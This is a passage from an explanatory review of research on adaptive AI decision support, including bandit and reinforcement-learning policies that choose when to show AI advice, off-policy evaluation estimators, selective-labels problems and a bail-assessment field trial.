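$$\theta_a^\top x-\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}$$

The first term is the estimated error. The second is large when the user has seen few similar cases with that support, so subtracting it makes the policy more likely to try that support. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the policy explores.

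Take an invented student who is strong in maths and weak in biology, with an AI that is good at biology and bad at maths. If the only feature is the subject, the score depends on how many questions $n$ she has answered in that subject with that support, and how many of them, $e$, she got wrong:

$$\frac{e}{n+1}-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 1, her first six questions might go like this:

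| Round | Subject | Score, no help | Score, AI answer | Support shown | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology | −1.00 | −1.00 | None (random tie-break) | Wrong |
| 2 | Biology | −0.21 | −1.00 | AI answer | Right |
| 3 | Maths | −1.00 | −1.00 | AI answer (random tie-break) | Wrong |
| 4 | Maths | −1.00 | −0.21 | None | Right |
| 5 | Maths | −0.71 | −0.21 | None | Right |
| 6 | Biology | −0.21 | −0.71 | AI answer | Right |

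The policy now treats the two subjects differently, but its only evidence against the AI in maths is a single wrong answer. The formula allows for this by shrinking the bonus for answering alone as she answers more maths questions that way. After 23 correct answers, the policy tries the AI on maths again, or after 11 if she gets one of them wrong. A student who often failed alone would get the AI back much sooner.

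The other algorithm looks up the eight most similar past cases and averages the user's errors under each form of support. It explores by choosing a form of support at random, which it did in the human experiments for the first 25 cases and for about one in ten after that.

### Which users gain from a personal policy

Bhatt and colleagues first measured the error rates of 20 people under each form of support, then simulated users with those rates. Some users had about the same error rate under every form of support, so no policy could help them. Others did best with the same support on every case. For the third group, who had a varying profile, the best support depended on the kind of case.

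There were two tasks. In one, users named the animal in a photograph, with no help, an AI's answer or a summary of about 50 other people's answers. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions in maths, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without an answer from an OpenAI language model of 2022. The table gives the extra errors per 100 cases, compared with the best possible choice of support, over the last 10 of 100 simulated rounds:

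| Policy | Photographs, same support always best | Photographs, varying | Questions, same support always best | Questions, varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never any help | 9 | 50 | 18 | 22 |
| Always the AI's answer | 22 | 35 | 18 | 12 |
| Always other people's answers | 23 | 27 | – | – |
| One learned policy for everybody | 18 | 15 | 19 | 12 |
| Personal policy, LinUCB | 17 | 19 | 12 | 7 |
| Personal policy, similar cases | 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

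The shared policy was a majority vote among policies learned for ten people. The personal policy based on similar cases had the fewest extra errors in every column, but its lead was statistically significant only for varying profiles. LinUCB did worse than the shared policy on photographs with varying profiles. Bhatt and colleagues suspect this is because LinUCB assumes linearity.

They then tested Modiste on 80 people, again comparing errors over the last ten answers. Thirty people classified 100 photographs each, with five people per policy. The personal policy based on similar cases led to fewer errors than every alternative, including the shared policy (p < 0.001). Another 50 people answered 60 questions each, with ten people per policy. Both personal policies led to fewer errors than no help, but on average neither did better than always showing the AI's answer. Most participants did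 better with the AI overall, although the policies often learned to hide its answers to maths questions from people who were good at maths.

The success on photographs is weak evidence for personal policies, because nearly everyone in that task needed the same help and one well-trained policy could have served them all. The researchers had blurred all the photographs except those of birds. They made the AI right only on deer and cats, and made other people's answers useful only on horses and frogs. The experiment still shows that a bandit can learn which help suits which case within 100 answers from one person. In the question task, where people's knowledge differed, the personal policies had no measurable advantage over constant advice. With only 100 final answers per policy, the study could have missed an advantage of several percentage points.

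### What learning costs the user

Scores from the last ten rounds leave out the errors that users made while the policy was exploring. For a simulated user with a varying profile, random support on photographs leads to about 37 extra errors per 100 cases, compared with 15 under the shared policy. Over 25 random rounds, the user makes between five and six more errors than under the shared policy. Even if the personal policy reached its final accuracy immediately afterwards, it would save only 7 errors per 100 cases, so the user would need about 80 more photographs to make up for the additional errors, and the session ends just before that. On the written questions, exploration adds only a little over one error, which the user would make up for in about 18 more questions.

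In a hospital, those early errors would affect patients, who would not benefit when the doctor later receives better support. Starting from a shared policy instead of random choices would reduce the harm, but the software would still have to test departures from that policy on some patients.

Modiste also requires the right answer to each case before the next one. This is a problem because people would not need to make the decision if the software could get the right answer immediately. Bhatt and colleagues leave delayed feedback to future work. A system might instead learn from practice cases with known answers, if people treat them like real cases.

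The algorithms also assume that a user's error rates stay the same, but users learn from the same feedback that trains the policy, so their error rates can change. One participant had expected the AI to excel at maths, found that it struggled, and stopped agreeing with it on any maths question. After a change like this, the policy's early records of the user are out of date. Giving recent answers more weight would help, but would leave even less data for each estimate.

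The policies worked less well for people who over-relied or under-relied on the support. The correlation between sensible reliance and the error rate was −0.47 for one algorithm and −0.59 for the other. Part of the correlation is automatic, since anyone who accepts a right answer gets the question right. But it also reflects the method's inability to teach people how to use the forms of support it chooses.

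### Personalising by over-reliance

A simpler approach is to measure one trait and use it to choose between ready-made policies. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, examined how often people follow bad advice as a possible trait. In their main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to fictional aliens by applying written rules to lists of symptoms. A right answer scored 1 and a second-best answer 0.5. The AI averaged 0.7, and the researchers counted over-reliance whenever someone's answer matched a wrong or second-best recommendation.

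Half the participants worked against a visible countdown. Among them, people who saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle and scored 0.74, while people who had to answer before seeing it took 55 seconds and scored 0.76. Those who saw the advice first therefore scored about 1.1 points per minute, compared with 0.8 for the others. Without the countdown, the two designs had similar times and scores. People who saw the advice first also over-relied on it more under time pressure, following 59% of the bad recommendations with the countdown and 41% without.

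The experiment is also relevant to Noti and Chen's scarcity effect. One group got a random mix of advice first, advice after their own answer, and no advice. Without the countdown, this group followed bad advice shown first more often than people who always saw advice first, but the difference disappeared with the countdown. Swaroop and colleagues think time pressure had already raised over-reliance, so scarcity could add little.

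People who over-relied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten, and they seemed to need different help from the others. On hard puzzles under the countdown, over-reliers in the mixed group scored 55% when they saw advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. This analysis was exploratory, and the tendency to over-rely may depend on the circumstances. In a separate experiment with 159 people, some five-minute shifts had the countdown and others did not. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted later over-reliance only if that shift had the countdown. A policy that learns about a doctor when she has plenty of time might therefore misjudge her when she is rushed.

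A follow-up study, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), measured overreliance quickly with probe questions, puzzles where the AI's recommendation is deliberately wrong. Two easy probes, which took about six minutes to reach, sorted people into over-reliers and others with 92% accuracy. That figure may be too high, because the researchers based the true labels on the same half of the session that contained the probes.

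They then gave 526 people one of four policies after the second probe. The policy for over-reliers showed advice first when the AI was certain and nothing when it was uncertain. The policy for the others showed advice first except on easy puzzles where the AI was certain, when they had to answer before seeing it. These are the average scores, in points out of 100 above or below the AI alone:

| Policy after the probes | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone |
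|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person's group | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| The other group's policy | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Always advice first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix | −10 | +9 | 0 |

For over-reliers, the matched policy was significantly better than every alternative. Among the other participants, no policy was significantly better than another. Across all participants, the matched policy did no better than always showing advice first.

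The results also point to a simpler design, which is to give everyone the over-reliers' policy. Under that policy, the other participants scored 8 points above the AI and took 40 seconds per puzzle, compared with 5 points and 51 seconds under the policy meant for them. If everyone had received it, the average score would have been about 6 points above the AI, with no need for probes or deliberately wrong advice. The gain came from adapting to the AI's certainty, and sorting people added nothing to it. Even this gain is optimistic, because the experiment treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, which no real system could do.

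Swaroop and colleagues think the matched policy worked less well than expected for the others because it started too early. In a preliminary experiment, people received mixed support for ten minutes before the policy changed. By then the others had apparently learned to check the AI's answers, and they followed wrong ones 22% of the time. In the main experiment, where the matched policy started after about six minutes, they followed 41% of wrong answers, compared with 18% among those who stayed on the random mix. The policy had changed the trait it used to classify them. A bandit can't account for this because it treats each case as independent.

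### Hints for a million students

A much larger study of online tutoring tested whether information about the person improves a policy. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) studied six science courses run by the CK-12 Foundation, an American non-profit. When a student answers a question wrong, the software shows one form of help, such as a hint, a paragraph from the lesson or definitions of key words, and the student tries again. To collect data, the researchers had the software choose the help at random more than 23.8 million times.

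The researchers used these records to compare two kinds of policy. A plain multi-armed bandit finds the help $a$ with the best average result $r$ for each question and gives it to every student. A contextual bandit also uses the student's features $x_s$, such as estimated ability and response time:

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\mathbb{E}[r\mid a],\qquad a^*(s)=\arg\max_a\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,x_s]$$

The main measure of success weighted a correct answer on the second try at 0.4 and the student's estimated ability over the whole session at 0.6. In a live test across 166,000 sessions, the plain policy did significantly better than random help. No single type of help was best for every question, so adapting the help to the question was useful.

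Schmucker and colleagues found that adapting help to each student added little. They examined 1,753 questions with 7,458 forms of help, and the effects of some forms differed between students. But the differences were often too small for a contextual policy, which takes the student into account, to improve significantly on a well-trained policy that doesn't. Personalisation helps only if the best choice changes from student to student. If a hint raises success by 20 points for weak students and 5 points for strong ones, and a definition raises it by 10 and 3, everyone should get the hint even though the effects differ.

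The tutoring results may understate what personalisation can do for AI advice. Experts had written all the hints, so the options probably differed less than Modiste's, which were no help and an AI that was right on only 29% of maths questions. Students may also respond to hints in ways that their ability and response times don't reveal. Similarly, in Yu and colleagues' study, radiologists' experience didn't predict how much they gained from AI.

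Finding such individual differences takes more data than most users produce. Schmucker and colleagues required at least 100 observations for each form of help. They cite an earlier study by Prihar and colleagues that averaged only 6.5, and in which a bandit barely beat random choice. Modiste's 60 questions, spread over four subjects and two forms of support, give about 7.5 answers per combination. That can reveal a difference of 60 percentage points between two forms of support, but reliably detecting a difference of 5 points would take roughly 1,600 answers under each.

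## A reinforcement-learning policy that chooses among four kinds of help

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning which action to take in each state of an MDP to collect the most reward over a whole sequence of decisions. Unlike a contextual bandit, it can plan for how help given now affects how well someone decides later. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used it to train policies for two goals, getting the current decision right and teaching the person about the task. The software learned offline, from recorded decisions, and did not experiment on users while advising them. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2024, and a revised version later appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

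### The exercise task

Participants chose exercises for fictional people. For example, Daniel is a 31-year-old cook who is obese, does little physical activity, and wants to become more flexible and lose weight. Participants chose between a set with pilates, tai chi and yoga and a set with running, dancing and rope skipping. The first set is better because it suits his goal of flexibility. A co-author who is an expert in exercise science chose the better and worse exercises for each person. Which set was better depended on one of four concepts: the person's goal, the right intensity, a medical condition, or safety.

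The researchers simulated the AI, which recommended the better set about three quarters of the time. It could also give a one-line explanation, for example that pilates supports flexibility. When the AI recommended the worse set, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For Daniel, it might say that running would push him to the highest intensity he could manage.

For each question, the policy chose one of four actions:

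- Show nothing.
- Show the explanation without the recommendation.
- Show the recommendation with the explanation. Doing this on every question is constant advice.
- Offer a link that reveals both if the person clicks on it.

It made this choice from five pieces of information, which together define the state:

| Part of the state | Possible values |
|---|---|
| The person's need for cognition | Low or high |
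| The concept that decides the question | Goal, intensity, condition or safety |
| The AI's recommendation | Right or wrong |
| The person's record on this concept so far | Above or below 60% correct |
| The person's score on three unaided questions at the start | Above or below 50% |

One part of the state has four values and the other four parts have two each, which makes 64 states. Need for cognition is a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Earlier studies had found that it predicts how people engage with AI advice. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four items from a standard questionnaire and split people at the median into low and high groups.

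The reward for question $t$ is

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,p_t+\lambda\,d_t$$

where $p_t$ is 1 if the person answers the question correctly. The other term, $d_t$, is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The weight $\lambda$ is 0 for the accuracy policy, 1 for the learning policy and 0.5 for a combined policy. If someone gets Daniel's exercises right but later fails an unaided question about goals, the three policies count this as 1, 0 and 0.5.

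### Learning from 142 people

To collect training data, the researchers had 142 people answer 33 questions each. Nine were test questions answered without help, and the other 24 came in two blocks of 12. Each person saw three of the four concepts. Within a block, the software picked one kind of help at random for each concept and used it for all four questions on that concept. It picked "nothing" less often than the other three kinds.

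Q-learning turns such records into a policy. It keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action, 256 entries in all. Each entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total reward that follows from giving help $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm goes through the recorded decisions one at a time and nudges the matching entry towards what happened:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

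Here $s'$ is the state at the person's next question. The step size $\alpha$ was 0.1 on the first pass through the data and shrank with each of the 200 passes. The discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much later rewards count, was 0 for the accuracy policy and 0.99 for the learning policy.

Suppose the entry for showing a recommendation in some state is 0.60, and the next record is of a person in that state who saw the recommendation and answered correctly. For the accuracy policy, the entry rises to 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.64. A wrong answer would have lowered it to 0.54.

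Entries for the learning policy are larger because each one includes rewards from the rest of the session. For example, if an entry is 5.0, the best entry for the next state is 5.2, and the person later passes the unaided test, the entry becomes 5.0 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 × 5.2 − 5.0), or about 5.11. Once the entries stop changing much, the policy picks the action with the highest entry in each state.

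The median entry was based on only nine records. If people in a state were right 65% of the time with one kind of help, nine answers would estimate that rate to within about 16 percentage points either way. Many of the 64 choices could therefore have come out differently with a different group of 142 people. Patterns that hold across dozens of states are more trustworthy.

The data on learning were even sparser. The 142 people made 3,408 decisions in the two blocks, and each decision had its own accuracy result. But they answered only 852 test questions afterward, so each test result had to serve as the reward for four earlier decisions.

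### What the policies chose

The accuracy policy mostly showed advice when it was right and withheld it when it was wrong. When the recommendation was right, the policy showed it in 9 of 16 states and showed only the explanation in another 5, whether people were high or low in need for cognition. When the recommendation was wrong, the policy showed nothing in 13 of 16 states for people high in need for cognition. For people low in need for cognition, it showed nothing in 6 of the 16 and offered help on request in another 6.

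For the low group, offering a link to the advice was nearly the same as giving no advice. In the training data, its members clicked the link only 21% of the time, compared with 52% in the high group.

The learning policies differed more between the groups. The high group's policy showed the recommendation with its explanation in 17 of 32 states. The low group's policy did so in only 3, showing the explanation alone in 16 and offering help on request in 10. This fits the idea that people who don't enjoy effortful thinking learn more if they have to work out the answer themselves.

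To check whether such differences could be chance, Buçinca and colleagues shuffled people between the two groups 1,000 times and trained new policies each time. For policies meant to improve learning, only about 2 shuffles in 1,000 produced a difference as large as the real one. About 1 in 10 did for policies meant to improve accuracy, so the training data did not clearly support treating the two groups differently for that goal.

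### Accuracy in two experiments

The researchers then tested the policies on new people. In the first experiment, 316 participants answered 21 questions with possible help, between two unaided tests of six questions each. The second had 964 participants, 15 questions with possible help, and tests of nine questions. People assigned to a learned policy got the version for their own level of need for cognition. These are the percentages of correct answers on the questions with possible help:

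| Support | Experiment 1, high group | Experiment 1, low group | Experiment 2, high group | Experiment 2, low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy policy | 75 | 70 | 75 | 77 |
| Combined policy | – | – | 72 | 73 |
| Learning policy | 66 | 68 | 67 | 68 |
| Constant advice | 67 | 65 | 69 | 67 |
| Explanation alone, every time | – | – | 69 | 70 |
| Random choice of help | – | – | 68 | 68 |
| AI alone | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |

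The accuracy policy beat constant advice by 5 to 10 points in all four comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. In the second experiment, it also significantly beat the learning policy, the random policy and the explanation alone. Random help did about as well as constant advice, so the gain didn't come from simply varying the help.

The combined policy's accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower, but the difference was not significant, with standardised effects (Cohen's *d*) of 0.08 for the high group and 0.10 for the low group. In the first experiment, the accuracy policy's 2-point lead over the learning policy in the low group was not significant either.

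Buçinca and colleagues report complementarity for people with a high need for cognition in the first experiment and for people with a low need for cognition in the second. In each case, people with the accuracy policy were significantly more accurate than the AI alone. Because the group differed between experiments, the results suggest that need for cognition did not determine who could reach complementarity.

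The experiments also can't show that tailoring the policy to this trait was useful, because nobody received the policy meant for the other group. Swaroop and colleagues' study of over-reliance did include people who received the other group's policy.

### Teaching people proved harder

The learning results come from the unaided questions at the end of each session. These are the percentages of correct answers:

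| Support during the session | Experiment 1, high group | Experiment 1, low group | Experiment 2, high group | Experiment 2, low group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning policy | 61 | 66 | 60 | 62 |
| Accuracy policy | 61 | 56 | 63 | 62 |
| Combined policy | – | – | 64 | 62 |
| Constant advice | 63 | 64 | 63 | 58 |
| Explanation alone, every time | – | – | 62 | 66 |
| Random choice of help | – | – | 65 | 62 |

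The learning policy's one success came in the first experiment, where people in the low group scored 10 points higher after using it than after using the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). But they scored only 2 points higher than after constant advice, which was not a significant difference (*d* = 0.06, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.48). In the larger second experiment, the lead over the accuracy policy disappeared.

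Neither experiment showed that the learning policy taught people more than constant advice did. In the second, the standardised effect was −0.18 for the high group (−0.48 to 0.11) and 0.19 for the low group (−0.15 to 0.54). The low group's interval includes a moderate benefit, so the study doesn't establish that the policy had no effect.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that the policy learned to choose well among poor options. Only one of its four kinds of help, the explanation alone, had earlier evidence of teaching people anything, and only from a single study. They also suspect that they weakened the second experiment when, to measure learning more precisely, they added test questions and cut the questions with help from seven per concept to five.

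Both explanations are plausible, but the result could also plausibly be due to chance. The first experiment compared the learning policy with two alternatives in each of two groups, and only one of those four comparisons was significant.

In the second experiment, people in the low group who saw only the explanation on every question scored 66% on the final test, compared with 58% after constant advice (p = 0.04), but they also followed the AI's errors more often. An exploratory analysis of the first experiment showed a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, people answered wrongly 72% of the time with the explanation alone and 63% of the time when they also saw the recommendation.

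In the first experiment, the correlation between over-reliance and learning was almost exactly zero (0.008, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.12). Researchers often take over-reliance as a sign that people aren't thinking, which would make it a sign of poor learning too, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that some people do think about a misleading explanation and find it convincing. They also concede that a favourable remark about one exercise may have read as a recommendation. Someone who sees only that running would maximise Daniel's intensity can easily guess which set the AI prefers.

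In the second experiment, the high group felt they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with constant advice, but their test scores were about the same with all three.

### The policy knew when the AI was wrong

No deployed system can have access to the third part of the state, which is whether the AI's recommendation is right. The researchers had this information because they decided where the simulated AI would err. They used it to train the policies, which then relied on the same kind of state in both experiments. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes the system as accounting for "how confident the AI model is", but the experiments used whether the AI was right instead of a confidence score.

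This matters even more when a question has only two possible answers. Information about whether the AI's choice is right also reveals the correct answer, so software with this information could have answered every question correctly by itself. The claim of complementarity is based on comparing people who benefited from this information with an AI that didn't have it.

A rough calculation suggests that this knowledge alone could account for much of the gain. In the high group of the first experiment, people working alone were right 59% of the time, while those who saw a wrong recommendation with its explanation were right only 37% of the time. The AI was wrong on 6 of 21 questions, so hiding just those recommendations would raise overall accuracy by about 22 × 6/21, or 6 points. The accuracy policy's lead over constant advice was 8 points in the high group and 5 in the low group. A rule that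 ignored the person and hid every wrong recommendation might have done about as well, but the experiments didn't include one.

A real confidence score would lead the software to hide some right recommendations and show some wrong ones. The same figures imply that people were right about 79% of the time when they saw a right recommendation, so hiding one lowers accuracy on that question by about 20 points. Suppose the software hid 70% of the wrong recommendations but also 20% of the right ones. Hiding the wrong ones would add 4.4 points to overall accuracy and hiding the right ones would subtract 2.9, for a net gain of 1.5 points. If the software still hid 70% of the wrong recommendations but hid more than about 31% of the right ones, always showing advice would be better.

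Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the simplification "is not realistic", but argue that it removes possible confounding factors and makes the findings easier to trust. It is reasonable for testing whether people benefit from well-timed help, but a hospital can't use the results to estimate how large the benefit would be with a real model.

The person's record on each concept raises a milder version of the problem, because the software updated it after every answer, but real outcomes often arrive late. The researchers reply that a delayed record would still be useful once it arrived. They also trained versions of the policies without this record, the initial test score, or both. The choices became more uniform, but these versions were not tested on people, so nobody knows how much the personal information improved accuracy.

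### The accuracy policy did not plan ahead

With $\gamma$ set to 0, the update rule does not use the next state. Each entry in the accuracy policy's table then settles near the share of right answers people gave with that kind of help in that state, and the policy picks the help with the highest share. A contextual bandit would do the same with those records. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this policy is myopic, but they take its success as evidence that their reinforcement-learning approach is sound. That success is better evidence for adapting help to the case than for planning over a sequence.

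Only the learning policy planned ahead, and it was also trained for a different goal. Neither its weak results nor the accuracy policy's strong results therefore show whether planning helps. A direct test would be to train two policies for accuracy, one with $\gamma$ at 0 and one with $\gamma$ near 1, and try both on new people.

The researchers argue for full reinforcement learning because help can change how people engage with later questions, and because rewards such as learning arrive late. Both points are true of real work. In this study, however, they handled the late reward by attaching each test result directly to the earlier questions on the same concept, which let them train the combined policy for both goals with $\gamma$ at 0. They note that a higher $\gamma$ would have made the policy favour learning more, because people who learn more also do better on later questions where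 they get no help.

The sessions were also too short for planning to help much. Participants answered at most 21 questions on which the system could offer help, and they couldn't switch it off. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation, planning helped because useless advice made people stop listening. The state in this study doesn't include any measure of whether a participant is still listening.

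## Estimating a policy's value from logged decisions

Testing every candidate policy on real patients or defendants would be slow, and the bad policies would do harm while the tests ran. Off-policy evaluation uses decisions recorded under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would perform. A designer can use one log to compare thousands of candidates and save live trials for the most promising.

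A model that makes recommendations is easy to test on old records because the designer can rerun it on every past case. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that nobody can rerun a person's decisions this way. The log therefore has to contain similar cases in which people saw different displays.

### Three estimators

Take an invented log of 200 decisions, in which the software showed advice at random half the time:

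| Kind of case | Correct with advice | Correct without advice |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Second kind | 28 of 50 | 34 of 50 |

The designer wants to know how accurate people would be if they saw advice only on the first kind of case. Let $x_i$ be the features of case $i$ and $a_i$ the display the person saw, and let $r_i$ be 1 if the person's decision was correct and 0 otherwise. The new policy would choose display $\pi(x_i)$.

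An outcome model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ predicts how often people decide correctly with each display. The estimate is the average prediction for the displays that the new policy would choose:

$$\hat V_{\text{model}}=\frac1n\sum_i\hat\mu(x_i,\pi(x_i))$$

The simplest model here is the success rate in each cell of the table. It gives 0.70 for the first kind with advice and 0.68 for the second kind without, so the policy scores 0.69. This estimate is right only if the model is accurate for the displays the new policy would choose.

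Inverse propensity weighting needs no model of people. It uses only the records in which the old display matches the new policy's choice, and gives more weight to displays that were rare. The propensity $e(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the old policy chose display $a$ for case $x$:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{e(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

In this log, 100 records match, and 69 of them are correct. Each matching record has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimate is 138/200, or 0.69 again. This method requires correct propensities, and the old policy must have had some chance of choosing every display the new one would choose.

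A doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses the weighted records to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat\mu(x_i,\pi(x_i))+\frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{e(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(r_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

It needs only one of its two parts to be right, either the outcome model or the propensities. Suppose the designer uses a crude model that ignores the kind of case, and predicts 0.63 with advice and 0.64 without. Or suppose the designer wrongly believes that advice appeared 60% of the time. These are the estimates for the new policy:

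| Estimator | Everything right | Crude outcome model | Wrong propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.69 | 0.635 | 0.69 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.717 |
| Doubly robust | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The same log gives 0.63 for constant advice and 0.64 for no advice. Selective advice has the highest estimate, but its 6-point lead over constant advice has a margin of error of about 9 points. The designer would need roughly 1,000 records to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Choosing the best of many policies on one log also favours policies that scored well by luck. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore uses a separate sample to estimate the chosen policy's value.

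Choosing a policy takes less precision than estimating its value. The designer only has to know in which cases advice helps and in which it harms, and many errors in the estimates don't change that. In a simulation in the same survey, doubly robust learning still found good policies when one of its two models was wrong, while simpler methods that relied on the wrong model performed worse.

If nobody recorded the propensities, the designer has to estimate them. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) warns against simply putting estimated propensities into the weighting formula and uses doubly robust scores instead. The bias of those scores depends roughly on the product of the errors in the propensity model and the outcome model, so two moderately good models can produce a good estimate.

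### What real logs leave out

Most decision aids always show advice, so their logs contain no cases without it. The weighting formula can't evaluate a policy that sometimes hides advice from such a log, because the propensity of hiding advice is zero. An outcome model will still produce an estimate for decisions made without advice, but it is a guess, because the log has no examples of them.

A small amount of randomness solves this, as long as the old policy gives each option some chance in every kind of case. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) makes this point about releasing defendants, where deciding by coin flip would be unacceptable. A hospital could hide advice on one scan in 20, but it would then need 1,000 scans of each kind to collect 50 without advice. Showing advice rarely also makes the estimates unstable. If advice had appeared on only a tenth of the cases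 in the invented log, one extra correct answer with advice would raise the policy's estimated accuracy by 5 points, compared with 1 point in the original log.

Logs can also be misleading when people choose for themselves whether to see advice. Suppose doctors read 100 easy and 100 hard scans, and advice raises their accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy ones and from 50% to 60% on the hard ones. They open the advice on 20 easy scans and 80 hard ones. Accuracy in the log is then 67% with advice and 82% without, so advice seems to lower accuracy by 15 points when it would raise it by 7.5 on average. If the software recorded difficulty, the designer could compare scans of the same difficulty. But if the doctors judged difficulty from something the software never recorded, all three estimators would be wrong, because both the outcome model and the propensities depend on recorded features. Statisticians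 call this confounding, and showing advice at random prevents it.

Randomizing advice does not help with outcomes that nobody observes. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, and an applicant who never got a loan can't default. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns if it was right. D'Amour encountered it while advising a microlender. He could check a model's predictions against repayment records when it rejected applicants the loan officers had approved, but not when it approved applicants they had rejected, because those applicants never got loans.

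Doctors call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if only some patients get the definitive test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong for everyone else. The error can be hard to notice. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), models predicting recovery after cardiac arrest were similarly accurate for patients with known outcomes but made drastically different predictions for patients whose outcomes were unknown.

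If recorded features explain who gets a label, the designer can correct for the selection, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does so with doubly robust methods. But a judge may see things in court that are never recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then support only a range of possible values. Designers can also ask experts what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and evaluates those patients separately because the experts' guesses are imperfect.

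### Records from before any advice existed

Many organisations have years of records of human decisions made without AI advice. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021), Gao and colleagues use such records to train an algorithm that complements the human decision-makers, aiming for more reward from the two together than from either alone. The algorithm learns from the same kind of feedback as a bandit but can't experiment. It belongs with the deferral systems described earlier. Such records can help estimate which action works best, but not how people react to advice.

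That missing part may be small enough to measure separately. In *Mind the Gap* (2023), Zhou studies policies that can encourage people to accept a treatment but can't compel them. If encouragement affects the outcome only by changing whether people take the treatment, and those it persuades benefit as much as anyone else with the same features, then its value for people with features $x$ is

$$\big[P(\text{take-up}\mid x,\text{encouraged})-P(\text{take-up}\mid x,\text{not encouraged})\big]\times\tau(x)$$

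where $\tau(x)$ is the effect of the treatment. A designer could estimate $\tau$ from old records, if nothing unrecorded influenced who got the treatment, and learn the take-up rates from a short trial.

For example, a treatment might prevent 20 relapses per 100 patients who take it. If a recommendation raises take-up from 30% to 45%, it prevents 3 relapses per 100 patients. In a second group, where it raises take-up only to 35%, it prevents 1. A policy with a limited number of recommendations would send them all to the first group, even though the treatment works equally well in both. Zhou therefore also considers fairness in who gets access to the treatment.

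### A field trial with a judge

The most careful test of these methods on a real decision aid comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, a judge releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It scores each risk from 1 to 6 and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends a signature bond or cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court made the assessment available in a random half of hearings.

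Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests and counted two kinds of error. A missed violation is a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. Unnecessary bail is cash bail for someone who would have committed no crime on a signature bond. Only missed violations can be observed.

Their solution depends on random assignment. The two groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to five more of those people in one group, then that group must have five fewer cases of unnecessary bail. Let $m$ be the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and offend, and $g$ the share who get one and don't, with subscript 1 for hearings with the assessment and 0 for hearings without. If unnecessary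 bail is $\ell$ times as bad as a missed violation, the change in total loss is

$$(m_1-m_0)+\ell\,(g_0-g_1)$$

Suppose in 1,000 hearings without the assessment, the judge grants 750 signature bonds and 180 of those people offend. In another 1,000 hearings with it, the judge grants 740 and 165 offend. Missed violations fall by 15. The number of people who get a signature bond and don't offend rises from 570 to 575, so unnecessary bail falls by 5. If both errors count equally, the assessment prevents 20 errors per 1,000 hearings. We can calculate this without knowing how much unnecessary bail there was in either group. The judge's unrecorded reasons don't bias the comparison, because the assessment was assigned to hearings at random.

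The method also assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision. That could fail if a defendant learned the score, which was possible because the lawyers on both sides had it too. The judge's decisions compared with the recommendations as follows:

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Without the assessment (943 cases) | With the assessment (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
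| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

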